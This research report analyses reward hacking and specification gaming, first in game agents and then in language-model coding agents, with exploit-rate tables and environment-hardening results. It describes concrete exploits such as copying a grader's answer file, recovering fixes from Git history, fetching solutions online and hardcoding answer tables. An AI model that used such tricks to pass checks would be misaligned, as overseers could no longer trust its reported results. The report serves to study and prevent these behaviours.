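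In the hide-and-seek arena, Baker and colleagues rewarded agents for reaching states they had rarely visited, and found that this worked less well as the description of the state became more detailed. When a state consisted only of the boxes' positions, agents explored and moved the boxes. When it also included the boxes' rotation and speed, or everything the agents could observe, they moved the boxes much less, presumably because trivial changes now counted as new states. Baker and colleagues concluded that in highly complex environments, a person has to choose which details should count. This is direct evidence that one kind of proxy gets worse as a world, or at least the agent's view of it, becomes more detailed.

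Mudireddy and Patibandla (2026) report in *PokeRL* that agents playing Pokémon Red still often repeat actions, open menus over and over, or wander around. They added several layers of rules to prevent loops and repetitive button-pressing. Some of these failures may reflect poor learning rather than specification gaming, since wandering doesn't necessarily earn reward.

### Phantom items in Minecraft

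Bowen Baker, who led the hide-and-seek work, later led a project in Minecraft. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) trained a model to imitate about 70,000 hours of online gameplay videos, then used reinforcement learning to teach it to make advanced tools. To make these, a player has to turn wood into planks, planks into a crafting table, and so on through a long series of items. Diamond tools take a proficient player more than 20 minutes, or about 24,000 actions.

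The reward for making an item depended on whether it appeared in the player's inventory. Dharna and colleagues describe a glitch in which the agent clicked an item in the game's recipe book and closed the inventory before the ingredients had moved into place. The item then appeared in the inventory and the agent received the reward, although the item was useless and Minecraft didn't count it as crafted. An agent that got a crafting table this way couldn't use it to make a wooden pickaxe, so its progress stopped there.

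Checking the inventory seems a sensible way to find out whether a player has an item. A designer would notice the problem only by knowing what happens when someone closes a particular menu at a particular moment. The agent could close the menu at that moment because it used a mouse and keyboard, as people do. According to Baker and colleagues, earlier projects gave agents ready-made crafting commands. Those commands would probably have prevented the glitch, so the more realistic interface also allowed the agent to game the reward.

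The glitch didn't become a problem when the researchers started reinforcement learning from a model specialised in the first few minutes of play. Dharna and colleagues describe this model as trained only on early play, but Baker and colleagues say they made such models by training the general model further on a narrower set of videos. In those videos, people repeatedly gathered wood, made crafting tables and used them properly.

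The general model had little experience of success, making an average of 0.19 crafting tables per hour of play, compared with 5.44 for the people hired by the researchers. If a crafting table earns 1 point and the items that depend on it are worth another 9, a phantom table earns 1 point and a real one earns 1 + 9q, where q is the share of the later points that the agent can expect to collect. If the agent doesn't know how to use a table, q is close to zero, so a real table earns barely more than a phantom one and uses up wood. If q is 0.5, a real table is worth 5.5 points, so an agent that knows the next steps has a strong reason to avoid the glitch.

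The researchers hypothesized a similar explanation, and Dharna and colleagues add that an agent that had learned the proper route would abandon the glitch even after finding it again. This holds only if the later rewards are large enough. If the task had been only to make a crafting table, knowing how to use one wouldn't have made the real table worth any more.

Prior knowledge appears to have had opposite effects in NetHack and Minecraft. In NetHack, the agent learned general skills from the language model's preferences. These skills were useful both for reaching the Oracle and for hallucinating one, and hallucinating was easier. The early-game videos in Minecraft, by contrast, showed people carrying out the intended steps. Rewording the instructions in NetHack had a similar effect to the videos, because it led the agent towards the intended route. What an agent knows therefore matters as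 well as how much it knows, and a forecast based only on growing capability would leave this out.

### How foreseeable the loopholes were

For each loophole, the table lists what had to combine for it to work and a check that might have revealed it. The table includes the boat race as an example of a flaw that a designer could find by examining the reward and one feature of the course.

| Case | What had to combine | A check that might have revealed it |
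|---|---|---|
| Boat race | Points for targets, and targets that reappear | Compare points per minute in the lagoon and on the course |
| NetHack camping | Points for kills, greater danger at depth, ranking by median | Ask whether a cautious agent could outrank a more ambitious one |
| Box surfing | Ramp, box, grabbing, and movement without touching the ground | Grab a box while standing on it, then move |
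| False Oracle | Edible monster, hallucination, and a check that reads displayed symbols | List every effect that can disguise a monster |
| Pokémon animations | Moving scenery, and a novelty reward based on the picture | Leave the agent standing still and see whether it earns anything |
| Phantom items | Recipe book, early closing of a menu, and a reward based on the inventory | List every way an item can appear in the inventory |

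The last three loopholes arose because the reward relied on something the game displayed, and the display could change without the achievement it was supposed to indicate. The robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object exploited the same weakness in human evaluators. A designer who knew about this pattern could look for other events that might produce the same display. In Pokémon Red, the designer would probably have found one by watching the game for a minute without touching the controls, but in NetHack and Minecraft, the designer would have had to search through a large number of game mechanics.

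Box surfing is harder to foresee because the reward was accurate. The seekers did find the hiders, so nothing in the scoring would have prompted a designer to test what happens when an agent grabs the box it is standing on. Even a rough list of the arena's actions and features (moving, grabbing, locking, boxes, ramps, walls and the outer edge) gives 21 pairs and 35 groups of four, and box surfing needs a group of four. The researchers could have tested 35 groups, but each group allows many different actions, and NetHack would have far more groups.

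These comparisons partly support the foresight claim. To foresee a loophole in the open worlds, a designer often had to know about several mechanisms and connect them, whereas the reward flaws in the boat race and the brick task took less knowledge to predict. But some open-world problems were also foreseeable, since camping was easy to predict and the Pokémon trap belonged to a type that researchers had discussed for decades.

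We can't tell from these cases how often agents game their rewards in open worlds, because people collected them, like the small-task cases, for being surprising. Klissarov and colleagues' work on NetHack provides a very small sample of attempted tasks. They trained agents on five tasks and found a clear loophole in one, or in two if killing a pet for points counts. They don't report gaming in the other three, which involved reaching a lower level, though it could have gone unnoticed. Five tasks chosen by one team from one game are far too few to estimate a rate.

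### Learning agents as play-testers

Game studios also have reason to look for unforeseen interactions. *Improving Playtesting Coverage via Curiosity Driven Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021), by Gordillo, Bergdahl and colleagues at the games company Electronic Arts, observes that testing all the relevant content becomes harder as games grow in size and complexity. Human testers can't easily cover a large map, and organising them slows development. *Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proposes using learning agents alongside the scripted tests that studios already run.

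Gordillo and colleagues rewarded agents for novelty, the same kind of incentive that kept Whidden's agent beside the water. Their agents learned the difficult movements needed to reach different areas of a complex three-dimensional map, where earlier exploration methods had performed poorly. In *Curiosity Driven Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for 3D Game Testing*, Ferdous, Kifetew and colleagues (2025) compared a team of curious agents with a single agent on several levels of a 3D game. The team achieved higher coverage by three measures and took less time.

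These results show that better exploration reaches more of a large world, which is a necessary step towards finding its faults. Coverage here measures how much of the game the agents reached, not how many loopholes they found. Suppose a map has 10,000 locations and the player can carry any one of 50 objects. Agents that visit 9,500 locations have covered 95 per cent of the map, but if they carry two different objects at each location, they have seen only 19,000 of the 500,000 combinations, or less than 4 per cent. They could easily miss an interaction between one object and one location.

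*Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery* (2026), a study of the ice-hockey game NHL26, deals more directly with exploits. It looks for exploits closely tied to success in the game, which here means scoring a high percentage of the time, and distinguishes this aim from covering the map and from imitating human players. The method tries to make the agents' behaviour more varied while preserving as much of their success as possible.

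Variety matters because ordinary training tends to reveal only the most rewarding loophole. If a game has five exploits worth 10, 9, 8, 7 and 6 points, an agent that finds them all will settle on the 10-point one. Once the designers fix it and retrain, the agent settles on the 9-point one, so revealing all five takes five rounds of training. All five were there from the start, though an observer might think the fixes were creating new ones.

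Play-testing could also give a rough estimate of how many loopholes remain undiscovered. Biologists use a similar calculation to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. If two independent groups of agents find 20 and 15 exploits, with 10 in common, the second group has found half of the first group's exploits. If it also found half of all the exploits in the game, there are 30 in total, and both groups have missed 5. This estimate assumes that every exploit is equally easy to find. The false Oracle and box surfing were much harder to find than a lagoon full of targets, so the true total would probably be higher.

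## Controlled experiments that vary the environment or the agent

Unlike case reports, repeated runs of the same task let experimenters measure the exploit rate, which is the share of runs in which an agent uses a loophole. Recent experiments have measured this rate in language-model agents, which work through a task by issuing commands and reading the results. Most found higher rates in longer or harder tasks.

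The exploit rate could rise in a bigger task for at least three reasons. The task may contain more loopholes. Its intended solution may be harder, which makes the same loopholes more rewarding by comparison. Or the agent may act more often in each run and so have more chances to use a loophole. The last two would increase gaming even if the number of loopholes stayed the same, so a rising exploit rate doesn't by itself show that loopholes multiply.

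### More chances per run

The effect of extra chances is easy to calculate. If an agent has the same independent probability p of using a loophole at every step, the chance that it uses at least one in n steps is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Steps in the run | Chance of at least one exploit at 2% per step |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% |
| 2 | 4.0% |
| 3 | 5.9% |
| 5 | 9.6% |
| 7 | 13.2% |
| 20 | 33.2% |

An experimenter comparing one-step runs with five-step runs would see the exploit rate almost quintuple, even though the agent behaved the same way at each step.

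The calculation assumes that exploits are spread evenly over the runs. If the agent instead exploited every step of one run in fifty and no steps of the others, it would still exploit 2 per cent of all steps, but the rate per run would stay at 2 per cent however long the runs were. Real agents probably fall between these extremes. The formula therefore gives a fairly high estimate of how much longer runs alone can raise the rate per run, and a trend that rises above it needs another explanation.

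### Longer chains of tasks

Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 language models released in 2024 or 2025 by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. The models could run commands and write files in a sealed-off workspace. The tasks belonged to four families, each with six steps: preparing data and training a simple model on it, tracing a fault through server logs, speeding up a program, and rebuilding a damaged dataset.

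Thaman copied a common workspace arrangement, in which the agent can read grading scripts and related files, and planted no loopholes in it. In one log task, the agent had to extract certain identifiers from a 50-megabyte file, which takes about eight commands. OpenAI's o3 found a file of precomputed answers intended for the grader and copied them out in two commands. A program outside the workspace checked the answers, and a separate set of rules flagged exploits in the record of commands, so a run could count as both correct and gamed.

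Overall exploit rates ranged from 0 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Thaman also linked the steps into chains of one to seven, in which each step needed the output of the one before. Rates were low for chains of one or two steps, rose moderately up to four, jumped to an average of 8.1 per cent at five, and levelled off or fell slightly at six and seven. Chains of five small tasks, such as validating dates or counting the functions in a program, averaged 2.3 per cent.

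Neither average is surprisingly high for five steps. A constant rate of 1.7 per cent per step would produce the 8.1 per cent, and just under 0.5 per cent would produce the 2.3 per cent. The models' overall rates appear to come mostly from steps tested singly. If so, compounding each model's rate over five steps and averaging the results predicts an exploit in about 19 per cent of five-step chains, more than twice the measured 8.1 per cent. The measured figure may be lower because exploits clustered in particular runs, or because the models behaved differently when later steps depended on earlier ones.

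A constant chance at each step would produce a smooth curve, so the sudden rise at length five needs another explanation. Thaman points out that step five is the first whose result the agent can't check for itself. In the data family, for instance, the grader tests the trained model on hidden data at that step. An agent that can't tell whether honest work has succeeded may be more willing to fake the result. If this is right, the jump comes from the kind of task at step five, and a chain that began with an uncheckable step would show the same rise from the start.

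The levelling-off is harder to explain this way, because step six also has a hidden check. Suppose each checkable step has an exploit rate of 0.5 per cent and each uncheckable one 6 per cent. The rate for the whole chain would then be 2 per cent at length four, 8 per cent at length five and 13 per cent at length six, but Thaman reports no such rise after length five.

There may also be too few chains to trust the shape of the curve. Each of the 13 models attempted five chains of each length, for a total of 65 per length. An average of 8.1 per cent is about five gamed chains out of 65, which is compatible with a true rate of about 3 to 17 per cent. A few more or fewer gamed chains could remove the jump or produce the missing rise.

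The comparison between 2.3 and 8.1 per cent is more useful because both kinds of chain had five steps. But the larger tasks had more files in the workspace, took more commands per step and were harder to complete honestly, so the comparison still doesn't separate the three explanations.

### Harder versions of the same task

Thaman also made a hard version of every step, with two to ten times as much data, tighter limits on time and memory, more awkward inputs and more decoy files. The hard versions were meant to increase the work of an honest solution without changing the available exploits. Successful honest runs took a median of 12 commands in the standard versions and 23 in the hard ones.

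Every model gamed the hard versions more often. The last column of the table, calculated for this report, shows what the hard rate would be if each model had the same chance of an exploit per command in both versions and only the number of commands changed, from 12 to 23.

| Model | Standard | Hard | Expected from longer runs alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
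| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.6% | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.8% | 3.6% | 1.5% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% | 1.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 8.2% | 7.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 9.7% | 8.6% |
| o1 | 6.8% | 12.4% | 12.6% |
| o3-mini | 7.1% | 13.8% | 13.2% |
| o4-mini | 8.4% | 15.2% | 15.5% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% | 21.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% | 24.9% |

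For the seven models that gamed most, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet down, the extra commands could explain nearly all of the increase. The upper rows provide the evidence that difficulty itself increases gaming, because their rates on hard tasks are well above what longer runs would produce. Thaman interprets these rows as showing a threshold, where training for general use suppresses gaming while honest solutions remain manageable, but the suppression weakens once they become too complex.

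The low rates are the least certain figures in the table. A model that never games in a few hundred trials may still have a true rate of about 1 per cent, and longer runs could raise that to about 2 per cent, so the increases for the two newest Claude models may not need any special explanation. Thaman acknowledges that neither increase is statistically significant by itself and relies on the pattern across all 13 models.

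Thaman describes ten instances of each task family per model, which makes 60 steps. One exploit in 60 steps would be a rate of 1.7 per cent, yet the reported rates for individual families go as low as 0.3 per cent. The published rates must come from more runs than the paper describes, or from a weighting it doesn't explain.

The hard versions also may not have contained the same loopholes. They had more decoy files, and Thaman elsewhere lists decoys among the material that could help an agent get around the task. Some of the increase might come from having more wrong files to open.

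### Planted loopholes in puzzle games

Planting the loopholes removes that doubt, because the experimenter can keep them the same while making the task harder. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* did this with three puzzles: Wordle (guessing a hidden five-letter word), the Tower of Hanoi (moving a stack of disks to another peg without putting a larger disk on a smaller one), and the 15-puzzle (sliding numbered tiles into order). Each game had two planted loopholes: a hidden file containing the solution, and a bug in the game's code, which the agent could read.

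The experimenters set five levels of difficulty by reducing the guesses allowed in Wordle from six to two, raising the number of disks from three to seven, and increasing the moves used to scramble the tiles from 5 to 50. Each of five models played each game ten times at each level, for a total of 750 runs. The exploit rate rose steadily with difficulty for most models and games.

The Tower of Hanoi shows why a fixed loophole can become more attractive as disks are added. Solving the puzzle within the rules takes at least 2^n − 1 moves for n disks, while a player who can ignore the size rule needs at most 2n − 1.

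| Disks | Fewest honest moves | Moves with the bug | Moves saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| 4 | 15 | 7 | 8 |
| 5 | 31 | 9 | 22 |
| 6 | 63 | 11 | 52 |
| 7 | 127 | 13 | 114 |

The same bug saves two moves in the easiest tower puzzle and 114 in the hardest. But harder puzzles also take longer to solve, so an agent playing by the rules has more opportunities to notice the bug and exploit it.

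Wordle separates the two effects better, because the harder games are shorter. The agents gamed more with two guesses than with six, so extra turns can't explain the increase, although the agents could look through files as often as they liked without using up a guess. The hardest level is also close to impossible, since an honest player with two guesses will usually lose. The Wordle result is good evidence that difficulty makes gaming more tempting, but not that the number of loopholes grows, since every level had two.

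Harder tasks can also reduce gaming. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* includes programming problems in which one test expects a wrong answer, so a program can pass every test only by giving that wrong answer. On average, models gamed the easy problems more than the hard ones, probably because the program must still pass all the correct tests, and a model that can't solve the problem will often fail to do that. Making a task harder increases gaming only if the honest solution gets harder while the loophole stays easy to exploit.

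*Hack-Verifiable Environments* also reports an experiment that kept the puzzle the same but made the loophole harder to find. At the easiest setting, the instructions in Wordle gave the location of the solution file. Later settings placed the file deeper among more folders and decoys, and the hardest also encrypted it. Exploit rates fell as the search became harder. Two of the five models used the file every time they were told its location and never when they had to look for it.

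In this small experiment, the larger world had no more loopholes, but they were harder to find. Gaming decreased, as the earlier calculation about random search suggests it should for an agent with limited search power. However, the size of the folder system and the depth of the file changed together, so it is unclear how much of the decrease came from size alone.

The exploit rate also varied widely with the kind of loophole. Across 12 models and 21 games, it averaged 34.8 per cent for a bug in the rules, 12.7 per cent for a solution file, 17.5 per cent for a file revealing an opponent's instructions, and 3.8 per cent for a file that could change those instructions. Doubling the number of loopholes in a world could therefore have a large or small effect on gaming, depending on which ones were added.

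These rates may include some innocent behaviour, because the detector counts opening a solution file as an exploit even if the agent was only curious. Curiosity is less plausible when an agent keeps using the file. When models played ten Wordle games in a row and could remember earlier games, they often took several games to find the file, but after using it once they almost always used it again.

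### Removing loopholes while keeping the task

Thaman's experiment comes closest to varying the number of loopholes. Thaman removed loopholes by making four changes to the workspace, a process often called hardening, and then reran the benchmark. The exploit rate fell from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent, while the share of tasks completed correctly barely changed, from 83.2 to 82.8 per cent.

| Change | Reduction in exploit rate when used alone |
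|---|---|
| Protect the grading files and reject badly formed answers | 41.5% |
| Remove files the task doesn't need | 36.9% |
| Check that the agent really carried out each step | 32.3% |
| Randomise file names or codes in each run | 20.0% |
| All four together | 87.7% |

If each change had removed its usual share of the gaming that the others left, the four together would have reduced gaming by 80 per cent. The actual reduction was slightly larger, so the changes seem to have closed mostly different loopholes.

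The agents and their goals were the same in both conditions, and doing the task honestly was apparently no harder, since success rates hardly changed. The difference in gaming therefore came from what the environment allowed. This supports the idea that environments with more accessible loopholes produce more gaming, which the difficulty experiments can't show. But Thaman removed known kinds of loopholes and measured the effect with rules written to detect those kinds, so the experiment doesn't show whether making a workspace more complex creates new loopholes.

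### Larger agents and longer training

The other half of the 2016 claim concerns the agent. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt's 2022 experiments are still a useful starting point because the researchers trained their agents from scratch and could choose how large to make them. They wrote nine faulty rewards for four environments: a traffic simulator, an epidemic model, a simulated patient with diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They then varied the size of the neural network by factors of between 100 and 10,000.

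In one traffic task, the agent controlled a car joining a motorway. The true objective was mainly to keep journeys short, but the proxy rewarded high average speed. Small networks merged, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped the car on the slip road and never merged, which can raise the average speed. For example, if 20 cars all travel at 27 metres per second after the merge, their average speed is 27. If one car stands still and the other 19 travel at 30, the average is 28.5, even though the stationary car never completes its journey.

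The true reward fell as agents became more capable in five of the nine cases, and in four of those it fell suddenly at a particular network size. A designer who tested only networks below that size would have seen a proxy that worked. Pan and colleagues warn that extrapolating from visible trends doesn't reliably predict such changes.

The researchers also varied the amount of training, the precision of the agent's actions and the quality of its information. With more training in Riverraid, the true reward first rose along with the proxy and then fell. When the traffic agent could control its acceleration more finely, its proxy reward stayed about the same but its true reward fell. In the epidemic simulation, more widespread testing gave the agent better information and slightly lowered the true reward, with no clear effect on the proxy. The effects of network size and training are the clearest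 evidence about search power, because changing either one leaves the environment the same.

Some of the conclusions depend on what Pan and colleagues chose as the true reward. In the epidemic task, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier and kept both serious illness and the average level of restrictions low. They lost true reward because it included a penalty for the political damage of early restrictions, which the proxy omitted. In the diabetes task, larger networks reduced the patient's medical risk but spent more on insulin, while the true objective was to minimise cost. A patient who could easily afford insulin might prefer the larger network's treatment.

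Pan and colleagues deliberately wrote all nine flaws into the rewards, so the number of flaws doesn't show how many a designer would leave by accident. One loophole, in Riverraid, was unplanned. They rewarded agents for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible, and some agents earned a high reward by exploiting a simulator bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game continued.

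Checking whether the proxy and true reward were positively correlated might have exposed the problem with the merging car, because the two were negatively correlated across runs of that task. The same check would have missed other cases, in which agents gamed a proxy that was positively correlated with the true reward.

### Training models to reason

Since late 2024, developers have used reinforcement learning to train many language models to reason at length before answering, usually on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a program can check. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* compared four models before and after such training. It tested them on eight tasks, three of which involved files or programming.

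In one task, the model acts as a sales agent who is $45,000 short of a quota on the last day of the quarter. The only valid new sale is worth about $30,000, so the agent can't reach the quota without recording sales it shouldn't, such as one that belongs to a colleague. In another, the model has to summarise several articles, but one file is empty. A scoring script checks only that every answer is between 200 and 500 characters long. A model that reads the script can invent a summary of the missing article and get full marks.

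The exploit rate was higher after reasoning training in all four pairs, by 32 to 170 per cent. The increase was smallest in the OLMo pair, whose earlier model had already learned from examples of other models' reasoning. The relative increase averaged 301 per cent in the programming and file tasks and 43 per cent in the others. One explanation is that reasoning training relies heavily on programming, so models may have learned there to game similar tasks. But without access to that training, the experimenters couldn't distinguish learned exploits from a general change in how the models reason.

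Greater ability may also account for part of the increase. Before reasoning training, some models made little progress in the file task, so they couldn't game it. If a model can't read the scoring script or save an answer in the right format, its low exploit rate doesn't show that it would avoid exploits if it were more capable.

Thaman found a much larger difference between two DeepSeek models. DeepSeek-V3 had an exploit rate of 0.6 per cent and DeepSeek-R1-Zero had a rate of 13.9 per cent. The models share their architecture and initial training on text, but DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly to imitate examples, while for R1-Zero it skipped that step and used reinforcement learning.

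| Task family | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Data and model training | 0.4% | 12.1% |
| Log tracing | 0.8% | 14.0% |
| Speeding up a program | 0.7% | 15.8% |
| Rebuilding a dataset | 0.5% | 13.5% |

That is a 23-fold difference, whereas the eight-task comparison found a 56 per cent increase between V3 and R1, a more polished reasoning model from the same company. The two comparisons used different tasks, and when one rate is close to zero, even a small difference produces a large ratio. R1-Zero also lacks the later training that developers usually use to make a model helpful and well behaved. Thaman accepts that the comparison can't isolate reinforcement learning, because everything after the initial training differed. The effect was in the same direction in both comparisons, but they give little idea of its size.

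Giving an already trained model more time to reason had a weaker effect. In the eight-task study, all six models with low and high effort settings gamed more at high effort, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. Each of the six also had at least one task in which more reasoning reduced gaming. For the two Claude models, the exploit rate was highest, or tied for highest, with no reasoning. More reasoning can help a model both find a loophole and notice that using it would be wrong.

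Clear instructions reduced gaming but did not eliminate it. When the file task included an instruction to skip any article the model couldn't summarise, exploit rates fell below 3 per cent for every model except Grok, whose rate fell to 7 per cent. A similar option to give up reduced gaming less on the programming problems with a faulty test. Telling models not to use the relevant exploit almost eliminated gaming in the sales task, but again had less effect on programming. A designer can write such a specific instruction only for a loophole they have already foreseen. In the puzzle games, some gaming continued under a general ban on cheating, and warning models that they would be replaced if they lost had little consistent effect.

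### Language models in a very small world

An agent's prior knowledge might matter less in a world small enough to check completely. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested this by giving language models text versions of the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small problems that Jan Leike and colleagues published in 2017. Each problem is a grid of squares that an agent crosses one step at a time. In some, the agent receives one reward while the experimenter keeps a second, hidden score for the true objective.

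One grid is a simplified boat race, with four arrows marking the direction of travel around a track. The agent earns reward for crossing an arrow in the right direction, and the hidden score measures progress around the track. GPT-5-mini, which had no training on the task, began stepping on and off a single arrow. It noted that it was moving back and forth but continued.

This untrained behaviour may not have been gaming, because the instructions didn't tell the models the objective or how they earned reward. All four untrained models also scored higher on the hidden measure than on the visible one, the opposite of what gaming would normally produce. When Çağatan and Zhao told one of them, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps, its hidden score rose from about −9 to 22. A related model that reasons before acting scored 48 without that instruction. Confusion about the task therefore accounted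 for only part of the failure.

The results were clearer when Çağatan and Zhao used reinforcement learning to train four models with between 1.5 billion and 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). Training on the boat race taught the models to step back and forth over one arrow. The two largest ended with a visible reward of about 22 and a hidden score near zero. Before training, all four had performed poorly and shown no comparable gap between the two scores.

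The untrained model that completed laps earned a visible reward of about 24, slightly more than the trained models earned by going back and forth. If the episodes were equally long, the loophole earned no more reward than the intended route. The loophole was easier to find, and training reinforced it before the models had tried a lap. According to Çağatan and Zhao, the models failed because they started out competent enough to read the grid and head straight for the nearest reward, so they never explored further.

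The researchers tried crediting individual steps instead of whole episodes, encouraging exploration in the instructions, giving the model a longer memory of its moves, and rewarding randomness in its choices. None of these solved the problem. The instructions to explore delayed the unsafe solution in another grid, but the model still settled on it.

Model size had a mixed effect. One grid contains a shortcut that reduces the agent's reward only when a supervisor is present, although the hidden score always counts it as a violation. In two of three training runs on this grid, the 7-billion-parameter model reached a visible reward of about 25 and a hidden score of about 10. The 14-billion-parameter model reached about 40 and 25, although its training hadn't finished. The larger model still used the shortcut, but it also scored higher on the true objective. In Pan and colleagues' traffic task,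 by contrast, the larger agent did better on the proxy but worse on the true objective.

These grids are simple enough to list every square and every move, so a language model can game its reward even in a small, predictable environment. The results can't be compared directly with the rates from Thaman's workspaces, because the models differ and Çağatan and Zhao measured a gap between two scores instead of counting runs that contained an exploit.

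### An experiment still to run

The most direct test of whether loopholes multiply would keep the agent and the goal fixed and vary only the number of interacting mechanisms. None of these five studies does this. The simplified hide-and-seek arenas came closer, but removing the walls also removed the reason for building forts. Wang and Huang's prediction about agents with more tools would need a similar test.

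Such an experiment could use a dungeon room in which the agent has to carry a key to a door, with an intended route of 20 steps. Different versions of the room might contain 5, 10, 20 and 40 mechanisms, such as water, ice and ropes. The number of possible pairs of mechanisms would rise from 10 to 45, 190 and 780, while the key, door, reward and intended route stayed the same.

Each version would need a control room with the same number of objects but no interactions between them, to measure how much the extra objects alone distract the agent or hide loopholes from it. If gaming increased in the interacting rooms but not in the controls, interactions would be the likely cause. If gaming fell equally in both, the extra objects would mainly be making loopholes harder to find. The experimenter would also have to repeat the test with more training, because a weak agent might miss loopholes in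 the fullest room that a stronger one would use.

The mechanisms would have to come from an existing game, or from programmers who didn't know the experiment's purpose, so that nobody chose the number of loopholes in advance. Before training began, the designers could list every loophole they foresaw, which would test the foresight claim on the same agents. Rules that search for known exploits wouldn't catch loopholes the designers missed, so the experimenter would need an independent check on whether the agent had carried the key to the door.

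## Records from the training and testing of language-model agents

Nobody has yet run that experiment, but developers who train language models to write software see agents search for loopholes on a far larger scale than a dungeon room would allow. In 2026, several of these developers published records of the loopholes their agents found. Most of the tasks are narrow, such as repairing one fault in a program, but the environments are open because the agent works on a computer that contains much more than the faulty program.

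### A narrow task on an open computer

Gui (2026) explains in *Coding or Cheating?* how developers usually make these tasks. They find an already-fixed fault in a public software project and return the project to the version just before the fix. The agent receives this version with a description of the fault. When it finishes, a verifier runs hidden tests that fail on the old version and pass on the fixed one, and the results determine the reward.

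The tests examine very little. *MACO-RL* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which nine tests decided whether a model had corrected the way an astronomy library reads one type of file. The agent has a shell, which lets it give the computer commands, so it can read files elsewhere on the machine, run other installed programs and sometimes download material from the internet. Episodes are also long. Late in one training run, Zhang and colleagues' agents averaged 111 steps on each task that involved adding a feature to a program.

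Most software projects use Git, a program that keeps past versions of their files. Gui points out that returning a project to an earlier version only changes which version is current. Later versions stay in storage until Git clears out unused data, which by default it does only after a grace period. A designer who opened the files of the earlier version would see the fault, as intended, but the fix would still be on the same machine.

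*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) reports a related problem in a public set of tasks whose designers had inserted faults into working programs. The designers hadn't saved each fault as a new version, so Git's ordinary command for undoing recent edits removed it. As with the false Oracle in NetHack, foreseeing the loophole meant connecting two familiar facts, in this case how the designers made the tasks and how Git stores changes.

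Developers could close the environment by taking away the shell and the network, but an agent that can't run the program it is repairing will struggle to repair it, and some tasks require downloading packages or models. Zarov and colleagues blocked the network where they could and otherwise wrote rules for individual addresses, because a complete block would have limited what the agents could do.

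### Repairs during the Avalon-M1 run

Zarov and colleagues work at General Reasoning, which trained a language model to act as an organisation of up to nine agents. The training used 147 environments, ranging from software projects to betting simulations. The researchers inspected the environments before training. During training, they searched the records of 10,000 to 100,000 sessions every one to three days for signs of trouble, such as many sessions with exactly the same score.

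During the run, they made 305 fixes in 114 environment repositories, the collections of files that define the environments. They grouped the loopholes by mechanism and, for each group, counted the repositories in which they had fixed at least one such loophole.

| Kind of loophole | Example | Repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Answer leaked in replies to the agent | Feedback on a failed attempt names the hidden tests | 60 |
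| Answer recoverable from the surroundings | The fix survives in the project's history | 14 |
| Work passed to an existing program | A server "written from scratch" starts a ready-made one | 15 |
| Stored table of answers | The program looks up outputs for known inputs | 2 |
| Constant answer that scores well | The program reports an error every time | 16 |
| Badly designed reward | The reward grows with the number of tools the agent uses | 11 |

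The average of about 2.7 fixes per repository covers more than loopholes, because many fixes dealt with sessions that crashed, tasks that nobody could complete or graders that marked correct work wrong. The loopholes in the table add up to 118 entries, and the same count for the other faults gives 216. The total exceeds 305 because the categories overlap. The division is also debatable, since an agent might have exploited some of the environments that graded repeated submissions, which Zarov and colleagues list among the other faults.

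One loophole of the fourth kind arose in a task to write a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run. The machine already had a compiler for a later stage of the work. An agent used it to translate the practice programs, then stored the results in a table. The designers had expected agents to try storing answers this way, so they tested each submission on altered copies of the programs, but they had changed only names and spacing. The agent's table lookup ignored both, so it matched all 518 altered programs and scored 1,247, against 289 for the best honest attempt.

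Another task, writing a graphics driver, could be gamed more simply. For one function, the correct result was a failure in 93 per cent of the visible test cases. The three highest-scoring drivers always reported failure and scored between 0.71 and 0.76. About four fifths of each score came from this trick. The best driver that did not use it scored 0.37. The designers could have found this reward flaw by counting the expected answers, and it could occur just as easily in a closed task.

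Agents could often get the same answer in several ways. After the researchers removed later versions of the software from one set of tasks, agents fetched the project or its fix from the internet in 24 of 66 sessions. Those sessions averaged a reward of 0.58, against 0.05 for the others, and accounted for about 87 per cent of the group's total reward. The online copies had been available all along, but the agents had less reason to look for them while the answer was on the machine.

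An agent can also bring outside information into the environment through its own memory. In a simulation of cricket betting, 61.8 per cent of bets won, while a well-calibrated market would have predicted 57.5 per cent. Zarov and colleagues suspect that the model remembered real match results from its initial training on text. If so, no change to the files or the network would have removed the loophole.

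Zarov and colleagues report that many kinds of problem first came to light through the agents' behaviour rather than code review. This supports the foresight claim, since the same team had inspected the environments before training. But they don't report how many loopholes the first inspection caught, so the share they foresaw is unknown. They also don't rank the environments by complexity. If each environment had its own repository, 33 of the 147 needed no fix, and it would be useful to know whether those were the simplest.

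### How training rewards a copied solution

Zhang and colleagues trained models on four types of task at once, including CodeWorld, in which agents add features to a program. Agents sometimes copied the missing code from places such as leftover build files and installed copies of the project. In one early run, they did this in 12.33 per cent of all CodeWorld attempts and 42.84 per cent of those that earned a reward.

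These two figures are enough to compare the success of the two kinds of attempt. Dividing each group's share of the rewarded attempts by its share of all attempts gives

(42.84 / 12.33) / (57.16 / 87.67) ≈ 5.3.

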